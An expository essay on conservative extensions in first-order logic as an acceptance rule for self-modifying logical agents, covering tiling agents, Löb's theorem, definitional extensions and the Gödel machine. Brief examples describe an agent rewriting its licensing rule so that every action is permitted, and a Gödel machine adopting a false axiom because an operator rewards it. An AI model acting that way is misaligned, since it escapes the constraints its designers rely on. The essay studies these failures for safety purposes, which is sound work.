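# Conservative extensions in self-modifying logical agents: adding axioms without adding theorems in the old language

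## Agents that act on what they can prove

A logical agent is a program that derives statements from a list of axioms by fixed rules and takes an action only when it has proved that the action will achieve its goal. Researchers in AI safety study such agents because they make precise the hard question of which changes a program may make to itself without losing the purpose its designers gave it. The agent's axioms determine what it can prove, and so what it may do. Logicians call an extension of a theory conservative if it proves no new theorems in the old vocabulary, and a designer could require a self-modifying agent to accept only conservative extensions of its axioms. Judging that requirement takes some logic, mostly from the 1930s and 1950s, and a close look at how the agent decides.

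### A small theory of numbers

Peano arithmetic, PA for short, is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a handful of symbols: 0, a symbol S for "the number after", plus, times, equals, variables, and logical words such as "not", "if … then" and "for every". The axioms are sentences of this language that the theory assumes without proof. Two of them govern addition:

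- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. The last line is a theorem. For example, to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we write 1 as S(0) and 2 as S(S(0)). The second axiom gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), and the first gives S(0) + 0 = S(0), so S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)). A machine can check every step from the symbols alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* includes in its definition of a formal system the requirement that a mechanical procedure can decide what counts as an axiom and what counts as a correct inference. From here on, "theory" means a set of axioms together with everything provable from them.

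Adding axioms to a theory can add theorems. Robinson arithmetic, called Q, is weaker than PA and has seven axioms, including the two above. It proves 0 + n = n for each particular number n, but it cannot prove the general statement that 0 + x = x for every x. PA adds induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and S(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it. The general statement then follows, because 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + x = x, then 0 + S(x) = S(0 + x) = S(x).

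So far these are only strings of symbols. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which all the theory's axioms are true. The natural numbers are the intended model of PA, but PA also has models with extra objects larger than every natural number. A sentence is a theorem of a theory exactly when it is true in every model of that theory.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is useless as a guide. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true in the intended model. Soundness is stronger than consistency, because every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false sentences about numbers or the world.

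### The agent and its licensing rule

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled self-modification with an agent that reasons in a theory of this sort. The agent takes an action b only after it has found a proof, in its theory T, of the sentence "b → G", where G states that the agent reaches its goal. This licensing rule permits actions but never requires them. A convenient way to build such an agent is to split it into a part that suggests actions with candidate proofs and a part that checks each proof and either executes the action or refuses.

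Fallenstein explains how a sentence of arithmetic can be about an action in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop. The agent is a computer program that returns its chosen action, and b abbreviates the arithmetical sentence that this program halts and returns b. The program has to refer to its own source code, which it can do by quining, the technique that lets a program print its own text. In the simplest case the program can return 0 or 1, and G is the sentence that it returns 1.

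The arrow in "b → G" is weaker than the ordinary "if". The sentence is false only when b is true and G is false, so it is true of every action the agent does not take. This is a problem for some designs. Fallenstein discusses, for comparison, an agent devised by Vladimir Slepnev, which proves a utility for each action and takes the action with the highest utility. Offered a choice between 5 and 10, such an agent may prove "if I take 10, I get 1". It then takes 5, and because it never takes 10, the statement it proved is true. Slepnev constructed a concrete agent that does this while reasoning in a sound theory.

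Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent avoids the problem because its rule relies on the implication only for the action it takes. For that action, b is true, and if T is sound, "b → G" is also true, so G follows. The drawback is that the agent looks for a good enough option, with G being "utility is at least 7", for example, rather than the best one. Fallenstein points out that the problem returns if the agent is asked to improve on some fallback option, since it must then reason about an action it will not take.

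The guarantee depends on the theory, and one false axiom can undo it. Suppose the goal is to open a gate, and the agent has two switches. The language of T, call it L, has symbols for the switches and the gate as well as those of arithmetic. One axiom of T is that pressing the left switch opens the gate. T does not determine what the right switch does, and in fact that switch has no wire behind it. The agent proves "left → G", presses the left switch, and the gate opens. If we add the axiom "pressing the right switch opens the gate", the enlarged theory is consistent, because it has a model in which the right switch is wired to the gate. It also proves "right → G" in one line. If the agent finds that proof first, it presses the right switch and the gate stays shut, even though the proof checker has made no mistake.

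Adding an axiom can permit new actions but can't remove existing permissions, because every old proof is still a proof. The rule for permitting actions treats a true new axiom, which lets the agent do something useful, the same as a false one.

### Changing oneself by building a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat an agent that edits its own code as if it were writing a new program, starting it and giving it control. This successor may reason in the same theory as its parent or in a different one, T′. Building it is an action like any other, so the parent must first prove "build → G".

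The parent usually cannot get that proof by working out what the successor will do, because a successor worth building will find actions the parent has not thought of. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) restates a requirement from the 2013 work as the Vingean Principle, under which a result about agents approving their successors should allow for a parent that cannot predict the successor's choices. The parent therefore has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only if T′ proves that its action leads to G, and so G will be achieved. The second step needs a reason to think that what T′ proves is true.

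According to the announcement of the 2013 draft, the reason to require proof rather than rely on tests is that the risk from testing accumulates over successive rewrites. Suppose that each time the agent rewrites itself, a test has an independent one per cent chance of missing a fatal fault. Over a hundred rewrites, the chance of missing at least one is about 63 per cent. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each rewrite. The only risk is that an axiom is false, which is a reason to be careful about changing the axioms.

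According to the same announcement, the paper's content is far from how a realistic AI would work, and first-order logic, which PA uses, is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip. One reader objected in the discussion that there are so many possible models of a self-improving system that work on any one of them will probably prove irrelevant. The reply used an analogy with chess. A description of a perfect player with unlimited computing power is a long way from a working chess machine, but someone who cannot give even that description is confused about the problem. This seems a fair defence of studying the logical agent first, though it gives no reason to expect that actual AI systems will resemble it.

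### How arithmetic describes proofs

To reason about a successor's proofs, T needs sentences about proofs. Gödel assigned a number to every sentence and to every list of sentences. A machine can check whether a list is a correct proof, so "x is the number of a proof in T of the sentence numbered y" is a checkable relation between numbers, and arithmetic can express it. Prov_T(φ) denotes the arithmetical sentence that T has a proof of φ, meaning that some number codes one. Con(T) denotes the sentence that T proves no contradiction, which amounts to "no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1".

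Three classes of such sentences matter here, and they differ in how much evidence would settle them. A check is any mechanical test on numbers that always finishes with a yes or a no.

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | some number passes this check | "this program halts": some number codes a complete record of its run |
| Π1 | every number passes it | "this program never halts": no number codes such a record |
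| Π2 | for every n some m passes it | "this program halts on every input": for each input n, some m codes the run |

Prov_T(φ) is a Σ1 sentence and Con(T) is Π1. The agent's action sentence b is also Σ1, since it states that a certain program halts with a certain output.

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because a proof can take a number that passes the check and write out the calculation. A true Π1 sentence may have no proof in PA, because no finite calculation goes through all the numbers. However, a consistent theory that contains PA cannot prove a false Π1 sentence. If some number fails the check, PA already proves that it fails, so the theory would contradict itself. Such a theory can still prove false Σ1 sentences.

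### Two limits on what a theory proves about itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that a consistent theory T does not prove Con(T) if T has a mechanically recognisable set of axioms and contains enough arithmetic (PA is enough).

The proof starts from a sentence γ, constructed so that T proves γ to be equivalent to ¬Prov_T(γ), where ¬ means "not". If T proved γ, it would also prove Prov_T(γ), because the proof has a number and T can prove that this number encodes a proof of γ. But T would also prove ¬Prov_T(γ) by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove γ. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if Con(T), then ¬Prov_T(γ)", which by the equivalence is "if Con(T), then γ". A consistent T therefore cannot prove Con(T), because it would then prove γ as well. The textbook *Logic, Computability,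 and Incompleteness* gives the details, apart from one condition on Prov_T whose verification for PA takes about a dozen pages.

The theorem does not rule out other proofs of consistency, since a different theory may well prove Con(T). The textbook also remarks that a proof of Con(T) within T would offer little reassurance, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

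Since T does not prove Con(T), adding ¬Con(T) as an axiom produces a consistent theory, even though the axiom is a false statement in purely arithmetical language. Even a perfect consistency check would therefore accept it. The agent at the gate could then have a third option, which is to start a program that goes through the numbers in order and opens the gate when it finds one that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. The enlarged theory proves that this search will succeed, so the agent may start the program. But in every model of that theory, the number that codes the proof is larger than all the ordinary numbers. A search that counts up from 0 never reaches it, and the gate never opens.

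Martin Löb proved the other limit in 1955. Löb's theorem, which holds for theories of the same kind, is that if T proves "Prov_T(φ) → φ", then T proves φ. Leon Henkin had asked whether T proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability in T, and it follows as a special case of the theorem that T does.

The theorem follows in a few lines from applying Gödel's theorem to T + ¬φ, the theory T with the negation of φ as an extra axiom.

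1. Assume that T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ.
2. Then T + ¬φ proves ¬Prov_T(φ), by turning the implication round.
3. If T + ¬φ led to a contradiction, T would prove φ, by ordinary proof by contradiction. T can itself establish this fact about proofs, so T proves "if ¬Prov_T(φ), then Con(T + ¬φ)".
4. From lines 2 and 3, T + ¬φ proves Con(T + ¬φ), its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem T + ¬φ is inconsistent. Hence T proves φ.

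The online article *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* uses the same argument but leaves the third line unstated, which connects the unprovability of φ with the consistency of the new theory. The origin of the argument is uncertain. Smorynski (2012), in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, recalls that he rediscovered it around 1974 and that Dana Scott told him Georg Kreisel had found it a couple of decades before. When Smorynski wrote to Kreisel, Kreisel denied ever having seen it. Another message in the exchange, also headed *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, quotes Smorynski's published history of the subject, which names Saul Kripke, in 1967, as the earliest discoverer he knew of.

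Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the statement "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it proves the conjecture itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts the general point in terms of trust, saying that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

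The parent's general argument fails when φ is "c → G", where c is some action of a successor that reasons in T. To conclude that c leads to G from the fact that the successor has proved it in T, the parent needs its own proof about c. Under the Vingean Principle, it should not have to supply one. Demski and colleagues call this a serious obstacle for logical agents and turn to agents that reason with probabilities, where, as Stuart Armstrong observed, Löb's theorem does not hold.

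An agent that relies on logic and needs more than T can prove must extend T, and each addition may yield new theorems of the form "b → G", which give the agent new permissions. An extended theory T′ is a conservative extension of T if T already proves every sentence of L that T′ proves.

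## Conservativity as a rule for accepting changes to a theory

Suppose T is PA, and we add a constant symbol c with the axiom c = 0. The extended theory T′ proves new sentences such as c + 1 = 1, but they all contain c. If T′ proves a sentence without c, we can replace c with 0 throughout the proof. The axiom becomes 0 = 0, the last line doesn't change, and the result is a proof in PA, so T′ is a conservative extension. The axiom that pressing the right switch opens the gate is not a conservative addition, because it is a sentence of L that T does not prove. Adding ¬Con(PA) to PA is also not conservative, for the same reason.

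### Comparing proofs and comparing models

Logicians call this property proof-theoretic conservativity, since it compares what the theories prove. Model-theoretic conservativity instead requires that every model of T expand to a model of T′ (*On a question of Krajewski's*, 2017). Expanding a model means giving meanings to the new symbols while keeping its objects and the meanings of the old symbols. For example, every model of PA expands to a model of PA with c = 0, because c can name whatever object 0 names.

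A designer may also care about only some sentences of L. T′ is conservative over T for a class of sentences, such as the Π1 sentences, if T already proves every sentence of that class that T′ proves. T′ may still prove new sentences of L outside that class. When no class is named, "conservative" means proof-theoretically conservative for all of L.

Model-theoretic conservativity implies the proof-theoretic kind. Rabe (2024) gives a short proof in *A Logical Framework Perspective on Conservativity*. The proof starts by assuming that every model of T expands to a model of T′ and that T′ proves a sentence φ of L.

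1. Take any model M of T and expand it to a model M′ of T′.
2. T′ proves φ, so φ is true in M′.
3. φ contains only old symbols, which mean the same in M as in M′, so φ is true in M.
4. M could have been any model of T. A sentence that is true in every model of T is a theorem of T, so T proves φ.

This helps in practice because it is often easier to interpret the new symbols in an arbitrary model than to examine every proof that T′ allows.

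### A conservative extension that the ordinary numbers cannot satisfy

The converse is false. One counterexample T′ adds to PA infinitely many constants c0, c1, c2, …, with an axiom c_i = c_{i+1} + 1 for each i. These constants form an infinite descending sequence, which the natural numbers do not contain. If c0 were 5, then c5 would be 0, and no natural number c6 satisfies 0 = c6 + 1. Any other value of c0 leads to the same problem, so the intended model of PA does not expand to a model of T′.

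T′ is nevertheless conservative. A proof mentions only finitely many of the constants, say none beyond c100. We can replace c100 with 0, c99 with 1, and so on, until c0 becomes 100. Each new axiom in the proof then becomes an equation such as 100 = 99 + 1, which PA proves. If the last line is a sentence of L, the replacement doesn't change it, so PA proves it too. *Integers can be infinite* shows that PA stays consistent when we add a constant for an infinite integer, using a similar argument that replaces the constant with a variable.

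The exact form of the axioms matters. Suppose we replace the separate constants with a single function symbol f, add the axiom that f(x) = f(x + 1) + 1 for every x, and allow induction on formulas that contain f. Induction then proves f(0) = f(x) + x for every x. Setting x = f(0) + 1 gives f(0) = f(f(0) + 1) + f(0) + 1, which is a contradiction. With separate constants, this induction can't be carried out because no single formula of T′ can contain all of them.

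In *Question about Conservative Extensions*, Heck (2012) asked a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics whether every model of a theory T can be made into a model of a conservative extension T′ by interpreting the new symbols. Several logicians replied with counterexamples. Schweber suggested a theory T that says only that the objects fall into two infinite groups, and a T′ that adds a function pairing the groups one to one. T already proves or refutes every sentence in its language, so any consistent extension of it is conservative. But if a model of T has one countable group and one uncountable group, the two can't be paired, so it can't be made into a model of T′.

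Smorynski added addition to the complete theory of 0 and successor. One model of the original theory consists of the natural numbers followed by a separate copy of all the integers. If a is in that copy, then a + a would have to lie infinitely far above a, but the model has no elements there.

Tait replied that the two kinds of conservativity agree if the model may gain new objects, and *Models of Positive Truth* (2017) makes the same remark. Suppose T′ is conservative over T and M is a model of T. We name every object of M and add to T′ all the sentences about these named objects that are true in M. If the resulting theory is consistent, it has a model that contains M, possibly with extra objects, and interprets the new symbols. If it is inconsistent, T′ refutes some sentence φ(m) that is true in M, where m stands for finitely many of the names. T′ has no axioms about those names, so it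 proves that φ(x) is false for every x. This is a sentence of L that is false in M, so T does not prove it, which contradicts the conservativity of T′.

According to *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments* (2017), conservativity guarantees that every model of T expands to a model of T′ only in a very expressive logic such as second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties and functions. If T′ adds finitely many symbols and axioms, a second-order sentence of L can state that some choice of meanings for the new symbols makes the new axioms true. T′ proves that sentence, so by conservativity it follows from T, and every model of T expands.

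The proof-theoretic definition is the relevant one for an agent whose licensing rule depends on proofs. Such an agent could reason with the endlessly descending constants, which cannot all name ordinary numbers, and any conclusion it drew in L would still be a theorem of PA. The stronger, model-theoretic property matters when someone wants to know what the new symbols mean.

### Consistency, chains and lemmas

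If T is consistent and T′ is conservative over T, then T′ is consistent. An inconsistent T′ would prove 0 = 1, and since that is a sentence of L, T would prove it too. If T is sound, every sentence of L that T′ proves is true, because T also proves it. A conservative step therefore adds no risk of a contradiction or of a false conclusion in L, but it provides no evidence that T was free of them.

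An agent that makes a series of conservative changes to its theory still proves exactly the sentences of L that it proved at the start. Suppose that T1 is conservative over T and T2 is conservative over T1. If T2 proves a sentence of L, that sentence is also in T1's language, so T1 proves it, and therefore so does T. Rabe proves a general version of this for translations between theories, of which extensions are a special case. The argument extends to any finite number of steps, and also to the union of an infinite series of theories, because a proof uses finitely many axioms and so is already a proof in one of the theories. *On Maximum Conservative Extensions* (2013) uses this fact for extensions that are conservative for one class of sentences.

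If T′ adds no symbols, its language is L, and a conservative T′ has exactly the same theorems as T. Each new axiom is then a lemma that T already proves. The agent can store these lemmas to avoid proving them again, but they don't settle any sentence that T leaves undecided.

### The acceptance rule and the licensed actions

These facts suggest a rule for a self-modifying agent: adopt T′ only if it is conservative over the current theory.

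Other fields use conservative extensions for much the same purpose. *Rôle of conservative extension*, a guide to writing software specifications, describes them as a way to protect the part being extended. For example, a general specification of lists should not restrict what the items can be. A specifier who declares an extension conservative must prove it. Conservative extensions are also used in designing ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for fields such as medicine. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (2025), a survey, recommends them when someone adds statements about new terms to an ontology and wants the old terms to behave as before.

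Suppose that all the licensing sentences, those of the form "b → G", lie in L. T′ proves every licensing sentence that T proves, because it extends T, and no others, because it is conservative over T. The agent is therefore permitted exactly the same actions under both theories. In the gate example, the agent could, under this rule, add a symbol for "switch that opens the gate" and any amount of theory about such switches, and still not gain permission to press the right switch.

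Conservativity concerns only which actions have a proof. An agent that takes the first action it finds a proof for may still choose differently after a conservative change, and one with limited time may find proofs it would otherwise have missed.

The condition that the licensing sentences lie in L is essential. Suppose the agent's designers number the actions and let the agent take action n when it proves "Safe(n)", where Safe is a new symbol. Adding the axiom "Safe(x) for every x" is conservative, since every model of T becomes a model of the new theory if we let Safe apply to all its objects, but it lets the agent take every action. Conservativity doesn't limit what T′ may prove about new symbols, so permission to act should never depend on them.

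The rule also does not remove the difficulty with successors. Suppose T proves that T′ is conservative over T, and the parent learns that its successor has proved "b → G" in T′. The parent can conclude that T also proves "b → G". To conclude that b really leads to G, it would have to trust T's proofs in general, which Löb's theorem still prevents.

*Self-Modifying Logic* (2010), a blog post, proposes a more permissive scheme. Its system searches for logics that derive everything the old logic derives, "but possibly more", and prefers those that are simple and give short derivations. The post intends this to let a system reach more powerful theories by adding one truth predicate after another, which the conservative rule would often forbid. But the stated criteria would also favour the false axiom about the right switch, which gives a one-line proof of "right → G", and even an inconsistent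 logic, which derives every sentence quickly. The sequel, *More on Self-Modifying Logic* (2010), treats changing logic as another action for the agent to evaluate by its expected results, and leaves open when such an agent would keep its old theorems.

### Combining extensions

PA with c = 0 is a conservative extension of PA, and so is PA with c = 1. Together, the two axioms prove 0 = 1. An agent that checked each proposal against its original theory could therefore approve both and end up with a contradiction.

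The acceptance rule avoids this clash because it tests each proposal against the current theory. Once the agent has adopted c = 0, adding c = 1 would make its theory prove 0 = 1, which the current theory does not prove, so the agent has to refuse. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the proposals. If the agent had first introduced c with no axiom, it would have to refuse both axioms, since "c = 0" would already be an unproved sentence of its current language. The clash can still occur if two copies of an agent extend their theories separately and later pool their axioms.

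Extensions whose new symbols do not overlap are safe to combine. The proof relies on Craig's interpolation theorem, a result about first-order logic. It states that if a sentence α implies a sentence δ, then there is a sentence θ between them, such that α implies θ and θ implies δ, and every non-logical symbol of θ occurs in both α and δ. Let T1 and T2 be extensions of T that have only the symbols of L in common, and let T1 be conservative over T. Then the two together are conservative over T2:

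1. Suppose T1 and T2 together prove a sentence φ in the language of T2. The proof uses finitely many axioms. Join those from T1 into one sentence α and those from T2 into one sentence β. Then α implies "if β, then φ".
2. The symbols that α shares with "if β, then φ" all belong to L. By Craig's theorem, some sentence θ of L follows from α and implies "if β, then φ".
3. T1 proves α, so it proves θ. Since T1 is conservative over T, T proves θ.
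4. T2 extends T, so it also proves θ. It proves β as well, and therefore φ.

An agent that has already adopted T2 may therefore rely on the old check against T when it adds T1. If T2 is also conservative over T, so is the combination of T1 and T2. The argument fails at the second step for c = 0 and c = 1, because θ could be the sentence "c = 0", which contains the shared symbol c and so is not in L.

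*Interpolative Fusions I* (2018) mentions that Craig's interpolation theorem is equivalent to Robinson's joint consistency theorem, which says that two consistent theories have a consistent union unless one proves a sentence in their shared language that the other refutes. In logics without an interpolation theorem, a conservative addition can stop being conservative when the underlying theory changes. *Deciding the Existence of Interpolants and Definitions in First-Order Modal Logic* (2023) gives an example in a logic with operators for necessity and possibility.

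The result covers only the axioms of T1 and T2, which matters for theories of arithmetic. If T1 has induction for properties that mention its new symbols, and T2 has induction for properties that mention its own, the combination still lacks induction for properties that mention new symbols from both. Adding this induction is a further change that the agent must check separately.

### Changes that the rule does not control

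The acceptance rule keeps all the theorems of T in L, including the false ones. If the wire behind the left switch breaks, T still proves "left → G", and so does every extension of T. The agent can't drop the axiom, because the rule only allows it to extend its theory. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence of L, so every extension is conservative and the rule accepts all of them.

An agent can also change what it does without changing its theory. Suppose it rewrites its licensing rule to accept a proof of "b → b" in place of "b → G". Every theory proves "b → b", so every action becomes permissible. A conservativity rule would still accept the change, because every theory is a conservative extension of itself.

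Conservativity also doesn't guarantee that the agent's symbols stay correctly connected to the world. If someone swaps the cables so that the command for "left" moves the right switch, the agent still proves "left → G" and presses the switch that has no wire. The definition of conservativity compares only sets of sentences, so the swap doesn't affect whether an extension is conservative. The same problem can arise within arithmetic. Fallenstein's sentence b refers to the agent's own source code, so if the agent builds a new theory into that code, the old b no longer describes what the agent does. The result about licensed actions assumes that b and G remain the same sentences with the same meanings, which a designer has to ensure by other means.

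### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A different approach is to test the whole rewrite by its results. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The initial code contains a problem solver, which interacts with the environment, and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

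The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's code, together with a proof that running this program now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Schmidhuber calls the statement to be proved a target theorem. If the machine finds such a proof in time to make the switch, it runs the program, which may replace even the proof searcher.

Leaving the code as it is would mean continuing to search, so the target theorem also accounts for better rewrites the machine might find later. Schmidhuber derives a global optimality theorem from this. If the axioms are consistent, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. In a relaxed version, the machine rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse.

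The two tests can disagree in either direction. Adding a symbol that the agent never uses is conservative, but the Gödel machine will not adopt the symbol if it takes up memory and brings no benefit. The Gödel machine could also accept an axiom that settles an open question in L, or even a false axiom, if it can prove that this would increase its expected reward, for example because an operator reliably rewards it for adopting the axiom.

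Both approaches rely on the initial axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that they are consistent, which seems too weak if "higher utility" is supposed to mean higher utility in the actual world. A Gödel machine that started with the false but consistent axiom about the right switch could prove that a rewrite that presses that switch is an improvement. Its proofs are reliable only if what the axioms imply about utility is true.

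Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, for example because its axioms are too weak. A change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher with negligible overhead should be easy to justify. A rewrite that hands control to a new searcher, whose proofs the machine cannot predict, looks much harder to justify, because a general argument that those proofs will be correct runs into the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

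The Gödel machine can also learn in a way that the acceptance rule would block. One of its instructions reads part of the machine's memory, which may hold input from the environment, and adds the contents to the current proof as a time-stamped theorem that doesn't have to be derived from the other axioms. An observation that the axioms did not already imply is a new theorem in the old language, so adding it is not conservative.

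Several systems from 2025 are named after the Gödel machine but replace its proofs with empirical tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving the benefit of most changes is impossible in practice. Whether an extra tool helps a coding agent, for instance, depends on the task and how the agent's language model was trained. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, lets selected agents modify their own code, and scores the new versions on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, performance on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. The language model and the procedure for managing the archive stayed fixed. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gödel Agent*, let a language model rewrite its own logic under high-level instructions, and also support the design with experiments.

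*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the original idea of a certificate for every change, but uses statistical certificates. The system accepts a modification only if the evidence for an improvement is strong enough to keep the risk over the whole series of modifications within a set limit. With a stricter limit, the system misses more real improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program that always reaches a decision can accept all improvements and nothing else, so some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in general.

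## Adding new symbols by definition

A definition names something the theory can already describe, so a self-modifying agent should be able to add one without gaining new theorems in L. First-order theories such as PA have standard rules for adding definitions, each with side conditions. An agent that follows the rules and meets their side conditions knows in advance that the extension is conservative. It doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary list of new axioms gives a conservative extension, which no algorithm can do in every case.

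### Naming a property

The simplest recipe introduces a new predicate P with the axiom "for every x, P(x) ↔ φ(x)", where φ is a formula of L and ↔ means "exactly when". For example:

Prime(x) ↔ x ≠ 1 and, for every y and z, if y × z = x, then y = 1 or z = 1.

This also rules out 0, because 0 × 0 = 0. To remove the new symbol from a proof, we replace each "Prime(t)" with the right-hand side, writing t for x. Take a short proof that no number has the square 2:

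1. Prime(2).
2. For every x, if Prime(x), then no y satisfies y × y = x.
3. No y satisfies y × y = 2.

PA proves the first line from the definition by going through the possible factors of 2. For the second, if x were prime and y × y = x, the definition would give y = 1, so x would be 1, which the definition excludes. After the replacement the proof reads:

1. 2 ≠ 1, and for every y and z, if y × z = 2, then y = 1 or z = 1.
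2. For every x, if x ≠ 1 and every y and z with y × z = x include a 1, then no y satisfies y × y = x.
3. No y satisfies y × y = 2.

The last line follows from the other two by the same rule as before, since the rules of inference work for any formula in that position. The defining axiom becomes "φ(x) ↔ φ(x)", which is logically true. If T′ has induction axioms for properties that mention Prime, each becomes an ordinary induction axiom about a longer formula. Every proof in T′ therefore turns into a proof in T, and if the last line is in L, it doesn't change.

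The replacement must avoid clashes between variables. To translate "Prime(y)", we must first rename the y inside the definition. Otherwise "y × z = x" becomes "y × z = y", and the formula is false of every number because y = z = 0 is a counterexample. The true sentence "some y is prime" would then have a false translation.

Rabe calls an extension "syntactically conservative" if there is a translation from the new language into the old one that leaves the old symbols unchanged. This property is stronger than proof-theoretic conservativity, and it gives the agent a method for converting proofs in the new language into proofs in the old one.

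The recipe has three side conditions, and dropping any of them can lead to a contradiction:

- *P must be new.* If we have already defined Prime and now add "Prime(x) ↔ x = 4", the theory proves that 4 is prime, although 4 = 2 × 2.
- *φ must not contain P.* The axiom "P(x) ↔ not P(x)" contradicts itself.
- *φ must have no free variable except x.* The axiom "P(x) ↔ x = y" holds for every y, so P(0) is equivalent both to 0 = 0 and to 0 = 1, and the theory proves 0 = 1.

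A contradiction is easier to notice than a false axiom that looks like a definition. If L already has a predicate for switches that open the gate, "x opens the gate ↔ x is the right switch" is an ordinary false axiom. Defining a predicate also requires a formula φ to start from, and some useful predicates have none. For instance, no formula of L picks out the true sentences of arithmetic, so a truth predicate needs other axioms.

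### Naming a value

Suppose T proves that for every x there is exactly one y such that φ(x, y). We can then add a function symbol f with the axiom "f(x) = y ↔ φ(x, y)". For example, PA proves by induction that every x has exactly one half, rounded down:

half(x) = y ↔ x = y + y or x = y + y + 1.

The translation replaces the function with a description of its value. For example, "half(7) + 1 = 4" becomes "for some y, either 7 = y + y or 7 = y + y + 1, and y + 1 = 4". In a nested expression like half(half(7)), we remove the inner symbol first. The translation also works inside a negation, because exactly one y fits the description, so a statement is true of some such y exactly when it is true of every such y.

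"Exactly one" requires both existence and uniqueness, and the new axiom can cause a contradiction if either fails. Suppose pred(x) is defined as the y with y + 1 = x. No such y exists for x = 0, but a function symbol in first-order logic always has a value, so the theory proves pred(0) + 1 = 0, which PA refutes. Setting pred(0) to 0 by a separate clause avoids this. Uniqueness fails for a constant d with the axiom "d = y ↔ y divides 6". Since 1 and 2 both divide 6, the theory proves d = 1 and d = 2, hence 1 = 2.

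### Naming a witness

We can drop the uniqueness requirement by using a weaker axiom. If T proves that some y satisfies φ(y), we can add a new constant c with only the axiom φ(c). For example, if the axiom says that c is a prime factor of 6, the extended theory proves that c is 2 or 3, but it doesn't prove c = 2 or prove c = 3.

To see that T′ is conservative over T, suppose T′ proves a sentence ψ of L. We replace c throughout the proof with a variable v that occurs nowhere in it. The result is a proof in T of "if φ(v), then ψ". Since ψ doesn't mention v, T also proves "if some y satisfies φ, then ψ". By assumption, T proves that some y satisfies φ, so it proves ψ.

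The agent must prove that some y satisfies φ before it adds a constant c with the axiom φ(c). This axiom implies that some y satisfies φ, which is a sentence of L, so the extension is not conservative if T doesn't already prove that sentence. For example, adding a constant for "a number that codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1" makes ¬Con(PA) a theorem. In the gate example, suppose the axioms imply that the left and right switches are the only ones. Adding a constant for "a switch other than the left one that opens the gate" then lets the agent prove that the right switch opens it.

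If T proves that for every x some y satisfies φ(x, y), we can also add a function symbol f, called a Skolem function, with the axiom "φ(x, f(x)) for every x". One variable can't replace all the values of f, so it is easier to prove conservativity using models. In any model of T, we choose one suitable y for each x and let f(x) be that y. The reference page *Skolem functions* states the general fact that every structure can be expanded in this way. Since every model of T expands to a model of the extended theory, the extension is conservative.

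The witness may depend on x, so a constant cannot replace f. For example, every number x has a successor y = x + 1, but if a constant c satisfied c = x + 1 for every x, then taking x = 0 and x = 1 would give 1 = c = 2.

Axiom schemes such as induction are a less obvious danger if they automatically apply to new symbols. The argument from models covers the axiom for f but not the new instances of the scheme. In PA the new instances of induction are also safe, because we can explicitly define f(x) as the least suitable y. Set theory without the axiom of choice has no such method for picking an element. A Skolem function that selects a member of every non-empty set is still safe to add by itself, but if the axioms for forming sets may also mention that function, the theory proves the axiom of choice, which the original theory doesn't prove unless it is inconsistent.

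### Definitions that refer to themselves

Adding the axiom f(n) = f(n) + 1 makes arithmetic inconsistent, because cancelling f(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1, even though the equation looks like a definition in a programming language. Yet many ordinary functions are defined in terms of themselves. For example, the powers of 2 are defined by 2^0 = 1 and 2^(n+1) = 2 × 2^n.

PA can define the powers of 2 by naming a value, because it can code a finite list of numbers as a single number. "2^n = y" then means that some list starts with 1, doubles at each step, and has y in position n, counting from 0. PA proves by induction that each n has exactly one such y, so adding the function is conservative, and the two recursive equations become theorems.

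This works because the calculation of 2^n always ends. In general, a proof that a recursive definition terminates shows that every chain of calls reaches a case with no further call, so the equations determine exactly one value for each input. The usual method is to find a measure, a quantity that decreases at every call and cannot decrease forever.

Some definitions that fail this test are harmless. For instance, a constant function satisfies f(n) = f(n + 1), though a program that followed the equation would never return. The slides *Consistently Adding Primitive Recursive Definitions in ACL2* generalise this example to any equation that sets f(x) to base(x) if x meets a stopping condition and otherwise to f(st(x)), where st gives the next input to try. Some function always satisfies such an equation. If applying st repeatedly to x eventually reaches an input that meets the condition, f(x)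 is the value of base at that input. Otherwise, f can have the same arbitrary value at every input along the path.

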